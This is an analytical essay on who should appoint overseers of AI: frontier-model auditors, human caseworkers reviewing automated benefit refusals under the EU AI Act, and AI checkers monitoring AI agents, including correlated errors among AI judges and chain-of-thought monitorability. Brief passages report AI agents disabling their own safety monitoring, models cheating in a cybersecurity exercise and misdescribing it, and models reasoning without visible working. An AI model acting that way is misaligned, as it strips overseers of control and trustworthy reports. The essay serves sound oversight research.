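Evaluators who work inside a company every day may come to see things as its staff do. Bank examiners face the same problem because they often spend years inside one large bank. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises America's national banks, generally moves its lead examiners to a different bank after about five years. AI evaluators would need a similar rule, and a ban on joining a company soon after evaluating it.

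David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, dismissed the plan as "regulatory capture". The suspicion is natural when a chief executive proposes rules for their own industry, because a rich company can afford compliance costs that a small competitor may not be able to. Limiting the rules to the most advanced developers would remove much of this advantage. The charge would be harder to answer if Anthropic could also choose its own evaluators.

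### Too few experts

Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people work full-time on safety evaluations of the most advanced models. They estimate that METR has 21 to 50 staff and that Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, has 15 to 20. The UK's institute has more than 100 technical staff.

This is a serious objection to requiring thorough audits of every AI company next year. It is a weaker objection to taking the choice of auditor away from the companies, because six audits need the same number of experts whoever assigns them. A random draw could, for example, assign a specialist in biological weapons to assess computer security, but the public body could avoid this by dividing the pool by skill before drawing names.

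The body that appoints auditors could also draw individuals at random instead of firms. Suppose 40 qualified people are available and eight of them are lenient. A single draw picks a lenient one 20 per cent of the time, but a random panel of five has a lenient majority less than 5 per cent of the time. The panel members could come from different organisations, with one member in charge. Working with strangers would make the audit slower, and a panel costs more than one expert, but an AI company can easily afford the extra cost.

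Brundage and colleagues suggest enlarging the pool of auditors by training academic researchers, many of whom have the technical skills and would welcome the income. Large accounting firms know how to examine an organisation's internal controls and could also help, working with specialists who understand the models. But an accounting firm that hopes to sell the AI company other services should not lead the audit.

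### Trade secrets

AI companies have good reason to worry about leaks. A stolen model could be worth billions of dollars, and an auditor who works for several companies might carry ideas from one to another. A company that chooses its own auditor can at least choose one it trusts with secrets.

Companies already let outsiders see very sensitive material. They show their financial records to auditors and potential buyers, and pay security firms to try to break into their systems. Brundage and colleagues describe precautions such as having auditors work on the company's premises, giving them monitored computers, and showing certain facts to only part of the team. These precautions work just as well when someone other than the company chooses the auditor.

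A company should be able to object to an assigned auditor who has, for example, just left a competitor. A neutral person would have to judge such objections strictly. If the company could reject three names without giving a reason, it could soon get a lenient auditor, as Italian mayors can where they choose among the names drawn.

A company can also use secrecy to hide a refusal to cooperate. Brundage and colleagues propose that if a company withholds access without a good reason, the auditor should draw a negative conclusion, as financial auditors sometimes do. This gives the company a reason to open its files, but it works poorly if the company can respond by replacing the auditor.

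### Political control

A public body that assigns auditors to AI companies could favour the government's friends. After the Supreme Court's decision in *Trump v. Slaughter*, an American president could probably dismiss the heads of such a body if it had the power to make rules or punish companies. An administration could then have the body assign its strictest auditors to a company that had criticised the administration.

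A lottery would make this harder, as long as the government did not also control admission to the pool. Brundage and colleagues want a separate body, modelled on the PCAOB, to set standards and inspect the auditors. Several governments would share the power to appoint and remove its board, so no single government could easily take it over. Sharing this power would require an international agreement, and the United States may not accept foreign influence over who inspects its most valuable companies.

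A simpler safeguard is to use both private auditors and government evaluators, and let each read the other's full reports. If a private auditor passes a model and the government's evaluators find a serious danger in it, one of them has to explain the discrepancy. The two would need different methods and sources of funding, since overseers who depend on the same company or ministry might well fail to disclose the same problems.

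## People assigned to oversee automated decisions

When an organisation uses software to make decisions about people, it usually also chooses, trains and pays the person who is supposed to overrule the software when it is wrong. In a benefits office, for example, a program may recommend refusing a claim, and a caseworker looks at the file before the letter goes out. The office bought the program, hired the caseworker and sets the caseworker's targets. An auditor hired by an AI company at least has other clients, but the caseworker has only one employer, which may not want to hear that its new software makes mistakes.

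### What the EU's AI Act requires

The AI Act divides responsibility for human oversight between the provider, which develops a high-risk system, and the deployer, which uses it. Software that assesses whether people are eligible for public benefits counts as high-risk. Under the final text, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, an overseer must be able to

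- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it goes wrong
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output
- stop the system safely.

Under the EU AI Act, the deployer chooses the overseers. The European Commission's *Article 26* page says they need competence, training, authority and support, but it does not list independence from the deployer. It also leaves the deployer free to organise its own resources. A court might decide that a caseworker with two minutes per file lacks the necessary support, but the Act sets no minimum time.

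The Act is stricter about systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it, though both can work for the deployer. EU or national lawmakers can waive this rule for police, migration, border and asylum work if they consider the rule disproportionate.

None of these duties applies yet. Under the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), they start on the same dates as the rules on outside assessors: 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as benefits, recruitment and credit, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Systems already in use by then are generally exempt until their design changes significantly. Those intended for public authorities must still comply by 2 August 2030, so a benefits office that already has its software could have more than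 three years left. The amendment also softened a general duty to train staff in AI. Organisations must support their staff's learning but need not guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level. The amendment did not change the requirement that assigned overseers be competent.

EU data protection law gives people a right not to face certain decisions based solely on automated processing, so an office has a reason to put a person in the process even if that person never changes anything. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, suggests a sensible response in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). Where staff rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the organisation should treat the system as if it were deciding alone and provide effective oversight on that basis.

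### Before the decision and after it

In 2023, the researcher Johann Laux distinguished between first-degree and second-degree overseers. First-degree overseers can change a decision as it is made, like a caseworker who reads the file before a refusal goes out. Second-degree overseers review the decision afterwards, like a tribunal that hears the claimant's appeal. At Meta, content moderators are first-degree overseers and the Oversight Board is a second-degree overseer.

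Someone also has to set the score at which the software refuses a claim. In a fully automated system, that choice may be the last human influence on a decision before it takes effect. Laux therefore thinks developers should also have some oversight duties, decided case by case.

An appeal tribunal is usually more independent than a caseworker, but it sees far fewer cases. Suppose the software refuses 1,000 claims a month, the caseworker sees all 1,000 files, and 100 of the refusals are wrong. If one in ten wrongly refused claimants appeals, a tribunal that never makes a mistake will correct ten of the 100 errors, and those ten people will have gone without money in the meantime.

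Laux identifies two challenges for both kinds of overseer. Overseers may lack competence, because they don't understand the system or because they trust it too much or too little. They may also have the wrong incentives. A caseworker may be tired, bored or short of time, and an outside auditor may want the next contract.

### Six principles of distrust

Laux bases six principles for overseeing AI, mainly in the public sector, on an idea from democratic theory. Democracies have fixed terms, courts and divided powers so that citizens don't have to rely on officials' good character, and this built-in distrust can make it reasonable to trust the system as a whole.

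| Principle | What it asks for | How it bears on appointment |
|---|---|---|
| Justification | Evidence that overseers can do the job | Sets qualifications and tests for candidates |
| Periodical mandates | Rotation of outside reviewers | Limits terms and reappointment |
| Collective decisions | Several overseers instead of one | Determines how many people to appoint |
| Limited competence of institutions | No oversight body with unchecked power | Favours several bodies over one |
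| Justiciability and accountability | Appeals, courts and sometimes liability | Hardly at all |
| Transparency | Published facts about how oversight works and how well | Can reveal who chose the overseer |

None of the six settles who should choose an overseer. Laux assumes that AI developers will pick their own auditors and proposes rotation to limit the damage. But a developer can still choose a lenient replacement, as a company can when it rotates its auditors.

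Laux argues that two people are almost always too few to gain from pooling their judgment, and that the rule on biometric matches would need a third. This seems too harsh if the main aim is to avoid false matches. If each checker would wrongly confirm 20 per cent of false matches, both must agree, and their errors are independent, only 4 per cent get through. The pair also rejects more true matches, 19 per cent if each checker alone would reject 10 per cent. But two colleagues with the same training and the same trust in the system will tend to make the same mistakes, and if their errors coincide completely, the second checker adds nothing. Appointing them from different organisations would help.

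In the fourth principle, "competence" means legal power, not skill. Laux worries that one expert body could come to dominate, and suggests that competing oversight providers might prevent this. But if the organisations under review could choose among them, these providers would also compete to be lenient, like Hadfield and Clark's private regulators.

Laux's justification draws on Ben Green, a researcher on algorithms and public policy who wants public bodies to show by experiment that their proposed human oversight works before they use an algorithm. Under the AI Act, a benefits office must assess the effects of a high-risk system on people's rights and describe its oversight measures, but it need not test whether its caseworkers catch errors.

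Laux was writing about a draft of the Act, and some details have since changed. The deployer's duties have moved from Article 29 to Article 26. The European Parliament wanted to tell overseers not to intervene where this would increase risks or make the system perform worse, but the final Article 14 leaves that out. The Act has also gained a right to complain to a national authority and a right to an explanation. According to the European Commission's *Article 86* page, the right to an explanation lets people seriously affected by a decision ask the deployer what role the AI system played and what the main elements of the decision were. The article does not mention the human reviewer. A claimant would learn much more from knowing how long the caseworker had the file and how often that caseworker overrules the software.

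### Two reviewers in the benefits office

Suppose the office judges its caseworker on speed. The caseworker spends four minutes on each of the 1,000 refusals and spots 20 of the 100 wrong ones. Upholding a refusal takes one click, but overruling it means writing a justification, which takes 20 minutes. In that time the caseworker could have reviewed five more files towards the monthly target. The caseworker therefore has a reason to let errors through, even though nobody has ordered it.

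Suppose an outside tribunal appoints the reviewer, pays the salary and decides whether to renew the appointment. The office then can't punish the reviewer for overruling its software. This reviewer spends 20 minutes on each file and catches 70 of the 100 errors.

Much of that improvement comes from time, which somebody has to pay for. The careful reviews take 333 hours a month and the quick ones take 67. Without enough time, an independent reviewer can catch fewer errors than a dependent one. If the tribunal can pay for only 67 hours, its reviewer gets through 200 files. If those files are chosen at random, they contain about 20 wrong refusals, and the reviewer catches 14 of them, fewer than the hurried caseworker did.

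The tribunal could catch more errors by concentrating on doubtful cases. If the 200 files in which the software is least certain contain half of all the errors, the reviewer will catch 35. EDPS similarly recommends that welfare systems alert a person when, for example, a claimant's income records conflict. But the office and its supplier decide what the software treats as doubtful, which gives them influence over what the reviewer sees, so the tribunal should pick some of the files at random.

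An office could stop penalizing overseers for correcting errors and still appoint them. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) lists five conditions for real oversight, one of which is that overriding the system "carries no career cost under a throughput metric". The office could stop counting files, or give credit for the time a correction takes. A tribunal with a long backlog, however, might set its own speed targets.

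Outside appointment matters more when the office wants the refusals to stand, for example because it has to cut spending. The office can then find other ways to discourage a caseworker from overturning them, such as a poor appraisal or a transfer. Even without such pressure, EDPS notes, staff may hesitate to overrule a system because they fear the consequences if it later proves right. A reviewer appointed by the tribunal has less to fear from the office. But the tribunal would then have a stake in any appeal against a refusal its appointee had approved, so a different body should hear those appeals.

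A cheaper arrangement would keep the caseworker and have the tribunal recheck 50 randomly chosen upheld refusals a month. The hurried caseworker leaves 80 errors among 980 upheld refusals, so the rechecks, if accurate, would find about four errors a month. A caseworker as careful as the tribunal's reviewer would leave 30 among 930, and the rechecks would find between one and two a month. One month's figures could easily mislead, but over a year the totals would be about 49 and 19. The tribunal could publish these totals, which would make it harder for the office to reward speed alone.

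### Do human overseers catch errors?

The catch rates in the benefits office example are invented, and real ones vary widely. In an experiment published in 2023, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. Very experienced radiologists got 82 per cent of the readings right when the suggestion was correct, but only 46 per cent when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 80 and 20 per cent.

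Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, tested 2,784 people on a task closer to office work. Participants looked at ten tables from company reports and judged whether a greenhouse gas figure, supposedly read by an AI, was correct. The researchers had written these suggestions themselves and planted errors in them. People caught 82 per cent of errors such as swapped digits, about 77 per cent of those where the figure came from the wrong year or category, and only 31 per cent of those that required understanding the reporting rules. With so few tables, the exact percentages depend heavily on which ones the researchers picked, but the gap is large.

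The experiment also tested the effect of the caseworker's extra paperwork. Some participants had to enter the correct figure when they rejected a suggestion, while others only had to click "incorrect". Those who had to enter the figure let more errors through but also rejected fewer correct suggestions, and their overall accuracy was no worse (68 per cent against 66). In a benefits office, this pattern would be worse for claimants, because a wrongful refusal can do far more harm than a wrongful payment.

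Overseers can also pass on a system's bias. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Germany and Italy. Each saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose whom to hire or lend to. Some decided alone, while others had advice from either a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality or a "generic" one that strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers told participants that relying on the generic AI might lead them to discriminate.

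The professionals were no more likely to follow the fair AI than the generic, discriminatory one. Without AI, they had somewhat favoured women. With the fair AI that preference disappeared, and with the generic AI they favoured men. Even when the AI rated one applicant clearly higher, they chose that applicant only about 55 per cent of the time, but this modest influence on each choice was enough to reverse the direction of the discrimination. The EU Policy Lab (2025), part of the European Commission, concluded from this study that human oversight alone cannot prevent discrimination.

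Some overseers do worse than they would by intervening at random. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) describes an experiment by Sele and Chugunova in which human monitors were less likely to intervene when recommendations were least accurate.

Results from child protection are more encouraging. In 2020 Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova studied an American child welfare hotline where a technical fault had produced some wrong risk scores. Staff were less likely to follow a recommendation based on a wrong score. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports a randomised trial, with a sample of 4,681, in which some child protection workers saw an algorithm's risk estimates while deciding which reports to investigate. Hospital admissions for child injuries fell by 21 per cent. The workers did not follow the algorithm mechanically, and Grimon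 and Mills calculate that people and algorithm together would do better than the algorithm alone.

These workers made their own decisions with the algorithm's help, and they could use information that it lacked. A caseworker who receives a stack of finished refusals has a duller job and less to add. This could explain part of the difference, and it is a reason to let caseworkers form a view of a claim before seeing the software's answer.

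Laboratory results may not carry over to offices. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) notes that most experiments on oversight use artificial checking tasks and researchers are only beginning to study how people oversee AI in real settings. Participants in an online study have no manager and no career at stake, so such studies probably understate the pressures on a caseworker.

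### What a different appointing body could not fix

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, list four things an overseer needs: the power to change the outcome, enough knowledge of the situation, control over their own actions (including the ability to stay attentive), and the intention to reduce risks. Outside appointment mainly helps with the last. Gaudeul and colleagues held follow-up interviews with 13 of their participants and found that professionals saw themselves as representing their employer, and put the company's interests above their own view of fairness when the two conflicted. A reviewer who works for a tribunal would not have that conflict.

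People who missed 69 per cent of the errors that required an understanding of the rules probably lacked the knowledge to catch them, and would probably miss them whoever had hired them. Bonuses for accuracy did not help in Beck and colleagues' experiment, and *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) reports the same for people who checked answers with and without AI assistance. This suggests that many participants were already trying and could not do better. But Beck and colleagues offered a bonus of only 75 pence, to the best tenth of participants, and none of these experiments varied who appointed the overseer.

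Overseers also need to find out whether their decisions were right. The professionals Gaudeul and colleagues interviewed complained that they got no feedback on their own decisions or the AI's, and wanted clearer guidance on when to override the AI. A tribunal reviewer who never learns what happened to the claimants would have the same problem.

Reviewers can't detect some faults by looking at one case at a time. Suppose the software wrongly refuses 12 per cent of claims from people born abroad and 6 per cent of claims from everyone else. Each refusal may look defensible, and only someone who compares results across the two groups will see the pattern. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes real-time checking of individual outputs from systemic oversight, in which people examine results over weeks and can have the system redesigned. The paper also warns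 of an illusion of control, where an organisation makes someone responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to do it.

Independent overseers can still lack the power to change automated decisions. In 2020, after the pandemic had stopped exams, England's exams regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm to standardise school grades. About 40 per cent of students got lower grades than their teachers had predicted. The EDPS notes that Ofqual had an external advisory group, but the group had no power to change how Ofqual applied the algorithm.

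The choice of overseer may affect competence as well as motive. Beck and colleagues found that people who were sceptical of AI checked its suggestions more accurately than enthusiasts, but also rejected more correct ones. A manager who championed the software may prefer a reviewer who likes it too, while an outside appointing body has less reason to. But attitude is a poor basis for hiring when an office can measure the skill directly. It could include in a candidate's trial files 50 refusals it knows are wrong, some of which depend on a difficult rule. If well-trained candidates with plenty of time still miss most of them, the office needs better software or fewer automated refusals, because no choice of reviewer will make the checks reliable.

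## AI systems that oversee other AI systems

Suppose a town uses an AI agent to pay its suppliers. The agent reads each invoice, matches it with an order and a delivery note, and sends the money. If it takes 50,000 steps a day and a person needs 30 seconds to review each one, the town would need about 52 full-time reviewers, and many of them would get to a bad payment only after the money had been sent. A second AI system can review every step as it happens, for much less money.

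AI companies check their own AI agents in much the same way. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, describe language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, as a common choice of monitor. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a system that includes a model that reviews AI agents' work inside the company, an AI agent that investigates further, and people who respond at the end. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, give another reason to delegate oversight to AI, which is that people find it harder to spot models' mistakes as the models improve.

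### Who controls the checker

The means of control over a human auditor have rough equivalents for software.

- Selecting the checker: the town can try ten checkers on last year's invoices in an afternoon and keep the one that raises the fewest alarms. This is opinion shopping, and it costs far less than sounding out ten accountants.
- Configuring it: whoever writes the checker's instructions decides what counts as a problem. If it reports only invoices above €10,000, the mayor's cousin can send two bills for €9,000.
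- Hosting it: whoever runs the computers can decide which records the checker receives and who sees its alerts.
- Switching it off: a town that dismisses an auditor must usually give a reason, but it can cancel a software subscription without one.

An AI agent that can change the settings of the system that monitors it has more power over its overseer than any Italian mayor had over an auditor. In October, OpenAI disclosed that AI agents running on its models had weakened its internal safety monitoring while carrying out tasks (ABC News, *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*, 2026).

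The developer of the AI agent knows the most about how the agent fails, but loses sales if a checker reports frequent failures. The town, which deploys the agent, has good reason to want strict checks on suppliers who might cheat it, but less reason to want them on the mayor's own contracts.

An outsider, such as Italy's National Court of Auditors, could choose the checker instead. But the Court would still need the town's records, and would probably rent the model from an AI company. If that company also made the AI agent, it would again have some control over the checker, because it could change or withdraw the model. Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, therefore want every audit to record who deploys, pays for, hosts and can instruct each system.

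### What takes the place of wages and careers

Hidden action and hidden information are still a problem when the agent is software. The town can see that a payment went out but not why the AI agent approved it. Asking the agent does not help much. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* describes AISI tests in which models that had broken the rules of a cybersecurity exercise called their behaviour wrong in fewer than half of cases.

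Who controls the evidence matters as much for an AI overseer as for a human auditor. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reports that a monitor given this text can be far more effective than one given only actions and final answers. A developer that withholds the text leaves an outside overseer with much weaker evidence.

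Concerns about wages and careers don't carry over so easily to an AI checker, which has no mortgage, no prospect of a job with the mayor and no client to lose. The financial incentive falls instead on the people who build and sell the checker, because the town may cancel a product that raises awkward alarms.

Training can also influence a checker the way wages influence a person. If the seller retrains the checker to avoid every alert that the town's staff dismissed, the checker will raise fewer alerts and miss some problems it used to flag correctly, even if nobody offers a bribe.

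A newer problem is that an AI overseer may share parts with the system it checks. An auditor and a mayor may have gone to the same school but still have separate minds, whereas the town's AI agent and its checker may be two copies of one model. If the agent accepts a forged delivery note, a copy of it probably will too. This is correlated failure, the tendency of two checkers to miss the same faults because they share components, training or blind spots. Outside appointment does not prevent it, because the Court of Auditors could choose an impartial checker that still misses the same faults as the agent.

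### Grades of independence

Ghanem and Al-Bander grade an audit from 0 to 3 on control of the auditor, shared components and the security of the evidence. The same scales apply whether the auditor is a person or an AI system.

| Grade | Who controls the auditor | What it shares with the audited system | Who could alter the evidence unnoticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The audited system or its operators | The same model version, instructions, tools and hosting | The audited system, because the evidence is its own account |
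| 1 | Another team in the same organisation | Some tools, safeguards or hosting, with a different version of the model | The operator or the company that keeps the logs |
| 2 | An outside organisation that the audited party pays | At most a cloud service, with another company's model and tools | A provider that invents a record before anyone signs it |
| 3 | A third party that appoints and pays the auditor, with enforceable access | No trained component, and a separate route to the data | Only someone who breaks the secure hardware that produces the records |

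The overall grade is the lowest of the three. If an auditor belongs to the regulator but runs on the same model as the audited system and relies on that system's account of itself, it gets 3, 0 and 0, so the audit gets 0. Ghanem and Al-Bander argue that strength in one area can't make up for weakness in another, because anyone who wants an undeserved clean report needs only one weak point. If a developer won't disclose its components, the grade for sharing can't exceed 1. A named person, never an AI system, signs the final opinion.

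The paper looks too generous in giving notified bodies under the EU's AI Act a grade 3, its top grade for control. The company that a notified body assesses usually chooses and pays it, which makes it grade 2 by the paper's own definition.

A single number also hides differences between audits. An audit with grades of 3, 3 and 1 gets the same result as one with three 1s, so the paper recommends reporting all three grades. A genuine record can also be incomplete. The paper cites a verification company that found 74 readings cut off at exactly its own tool's size limit. Each reading could have carried a valid signature and still left out the page's last lines.

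### When both miss the same fault

Let pA be the chance that the AI agent misses a fault and pB the chance that the checker does. The correlation between their misses, ρ, is 0 if the two fail independently and 1 if they always fail together. The chance that both miss the fault is

pA·pB + ρ·√(pA(1 − pA)·pB(1 − pB))

If the AI agent and the checker each miss one fault in ten, the probability that both miss a given fault is 0.01 + 0.09ρ, where ρ is the correlation between their misses. This probability rises from 0.01 at ρ = 0 to 0.055 at ρ = 0.5 and 0.1 at ρ = 1. Out of 1,000 faults, the AI agent misses 100. At ρ = 0.5, the checker catches only 45 of those, even though it catches 90 per cent of all faults.

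Adding more checkers helps less than one might expect. If every pair has the same correlation, n checkers are worth

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. The formula comes from survey sampling, where neighbours tend to give similar answers. At ρ = 0.5 it equals 2n / (n + 1), which is always less than 2. Three checkers are worth 1.5 independent ones, nine are worth 1.8, and 99 are worth 1.98.

This limit applies when the checkers vote or when someone averages their scores. If a single alarm is enough to stop a payment, a faulty one gets through only when every checker misses the fault, so extra checkers may help more. But they also raise more false alarms. If nine checkers each wrongly flag 2 per cent of good invoices, independently of one another, the town will have to look into about 17 per cent of the good invoices.

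Systems can fail together even without shared components, because some inputs are hard for everyone to handle. In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson found that 27 independently written versions of a program failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

### How often AI judges make the same mistakes

Researchers have measured correlated failure mostly in AI judges, which are models that grade text or other models' answers. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) gave nine models from seven companies 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. An answer counted as correct if most of 100 human annotators had chosen it.

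The nine judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.391, which made the panel equivalent to 2.18 independent judges. At that correlation, a panel of any size would be equivalent to at most about 2.6 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 items, whereas nine independent judges would be expected to all be wrong on fewer than one. The panel's majority vote was right 72.0 per cent of the time, compared with 71.8 per cent for the best single judge. On two other sets of questions, the best judge beat the panel. More sophisticated ways of combining the votes recovered at most 11 per cent of the accuracy lost to correlation.

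Some of these errors may be reasonable readings that most annotators didn't share, since people disagreed a lot on a third of the items. But Kohli found nearly the same result, 2.0 independent votes, when the judges picked the better of two answers, a task the panel got right 93 per cent of the time. Ambiguous sentences therefore can't be the whole explanation.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent if they had picked at random. Errors were more similar among models from the same company, and among more accurate models even when they came from different companies. Goel and colleagues also found that more capable models made more similar mistakes.

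Many of the models in these comparisons are now old, but the pattern persists. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 per cent. At least one of the 15 answered correctly on 98.4 per cent of questions, but the vote could not identify which one. A tempting wrong option can fool people too, so the 87 per cent partly reflects how the questions were written.

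In forecasting, the correlation looks even higher. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) puts it at 0.771 on average for models from three companies, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. By the formula above, the three models are equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters. Some of this correlation is unavoidable, because the same events will surprise even excellent forecasters.

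### Favouring similar models

Shared mistakes can make an AI judge lenient even if it has no bias towards the model it grades. If both hold the same false belief, the judge marks the false answer as correct. Kim and colleagues found that judges overstated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, especially those from the same company. They also understated the accuracy of stronger models, because a judge that gets a question wrong can't recognise the right answer. A town that buys a cheap, weaker model to check an expensive AI agent may therefore see correct work marked as wrong.

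Goel and colleagues tested nine AI judges and found that models resembling the judge got higher scores, even after controlling for accuracy. In one example of how much this can distort a comparison, a large Qwen model judged a small Qwen model to be right 71 per cent of the time and a rival Llama model 67 per cent of the time. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, the small Qwen model scored 41 per cent and the Llama model 51 per cent.

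An AI judge may prefer its own answers because they are better, not because it is biased. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) separates the two by comparing the judge's score with a "gold" judgment that stands in for the answer's true quality. If a judge gives its own answer 8 out of 10 and a rival's 6, and the gold scores are also 8 and 6, its preference is accurate. If the gold scores are both 6, the extra two points are bias. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) reviews several studies that try to adjust for quality in this way, and some still find that judges favour models from their own family.

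Hiding which model wrote an answer does little to stop AI judges from favouring their own. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of answers to medical questions, every judge ranked its own answer more favourably than outside judges did. Judges favoured other answers from their own model family by about as much. Revealing which model had written each answer reduced the bias by about 8 per cent. The judges seem to prefer text that resembles their own.

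A rule that an AI overseer must come from a different company than the system it checks is worth having, but it would miss much of the resemblance between models. Rules against hiring relatives work because people generally know who their relatives are, whereas similarities between models are harder to identify.

### What the audit model assumes

Ghanem and Al-Bander estimate how many faults different audits would report in an example where an AI agent checks a company's purchases. For the kind of fault each audit handles worst, an outside firm that uses the agent's own model on well-protected records would report 8.9 per cent of those the agent had missed. An internal team with entirely different technology and secure records would report 51.6 per cent. On these figures, changing the technology matters much more than bringing in an outsider.

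These figures are calculated, not observed in real audits. For faults that leave a usable record, the model multiplies the auditor's chance of catching a fault by its chance of reporting a fault it has caught. Ghanem and Al-Bander assume that an internal team reports 60 per cent of the faults it catches, an outside firm paid by the company reports 90 per cent, and an auditor appointed and paid by a third party reports all of them. They also assume that shared causes account for 90 per cent of a checker's misses when it uses the same AI model as the agent, and 46 per cent when the two use models from different companies. They derive the 46 per cent from Kohli's panel, whose judges were grading sentences rather than auditing.

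The assumption that outside firms report 90 per cent of the faults they find is hard to accept given the evidence from Gujarat, where auditors paid by the plants reported only about an eighth of the violations of the dust limit. If the rate were 12 per cent, an outside audit with the best technology would report 10 per cent of all faults instead of 77. If a regulator appointed and paid the same auditor, the model's figure would still be 86 per cent. Changing who appoints and pays the auditor would then add 76 percentage points, compared with 9 under the original assumptions.

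Gujarat's figure is probably too low for this purpose, because many of the auditors there never took the measurements, and software may well be more diligent. But it shows that we can't use the model to determine whether control or technology matters more until someone measures how often auditors of AI systems report what they find.

The model also doesn't establish how much a larger panel would help. With the correlation it takes from Kohli's judges, and a one-in-ten chance that each checker misses a fault, 46 faults in 1,000 could escape a panel of any size. This would happen if some faults are undetectable to every model of a certain type. But the same correlation could arise because faults vary in difficulty, and then nine checkers would together miss only about 9 in 1,000. Measuring pairs of checkers can't distinguish these cases, so researchers would have to plant known faults and test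 panels of three or more. Ghanem and Al-Bander propose such an experiment, but nobody has run it yet.

### Choosing a checker that fails differently

An appointing body that picks the most accurate checker may pick the wrong one. Suppose the AI agent misses 10 per cent of faults. One candidate checker also misses 10 per cent, with a correlation of 0.5, so 5.5 per cent of faults escape both. Another misses 30 per cent but has a correlation of only 0.1. The formula gives

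0.1 × 0.3 + 0.1 × √(0.1 × 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.7) = 0.044

The weaker checker lets fewer faults through. It would do about as well as the stronger one even if it missed 40 per cent of faults, though it might raise more false alarms.

A town can choose a checker by planting false invoices, much as Rahman's restaurant owner takes money from her own till. It should first see which false invoices the AI agent misses, then choose the checker that catches the most of those. The Court of Auditors could write the invoices and keep them secret from sellers.

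Some checks don't need AI. An ordinary program, which shares no training with the AI agent, can compare each invoice with the order, the delivery and every earlier invoice. It would reliably catch a bill submitted twice, but it can't judge whether the town needed the road repaved. A human reviewer, who also shares no components with the agent, might be able to judge that but could read only a small sample of the invoices.

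If the checker is a rival company's model, the developer may not want that company to see how its AI agent works, and the rival might be pleased to find faults in the agent. The town could run the checker on its own computers, or on the Court's, if the model's owner allows it. This is easier with models that anyone can download, one of which may be good enough even if it is some months behind the best.

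### Monitoring in December 2026

AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how well people can tell what an AI system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other evidence. It cautions that many monitoring techniques are new and that their limits are poorly understood. In May, *Loss of Oversight*, by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, drew on 25 expert interviews and other evidence to assess how oversight might become harder as AI develops. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), published on 2 December, reports results from its pre-release tests of new models. Several properties that make monitoring possible are weakening, and Taylor and colleagues write that some are weakening faster than they had expected.

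One of these properties is the need to write things down. If a model can solve a hard problem only by working through it in writing, a checker can read the working. AISI measured how hard a maths problem models could solve without writing any working. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the tests, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. Earlier models had solved only problems that would take the student up to about six minutes. AISI still considers monitoring useful but sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself.

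As models get better at working without writing out their reasoning, a checker that depends on written reasoning will have less to read, whoever appointed it. A model with this ability may still write out its reasoning most of the time, and results from maths problems may not carry over to a plan to misuse public money. An outside appointing body can't make a model show its working, but it can insist on evidence that neither the AI agent nor its developer produces. In the town's case, that could be the bank's record of every payment and the account it went to.
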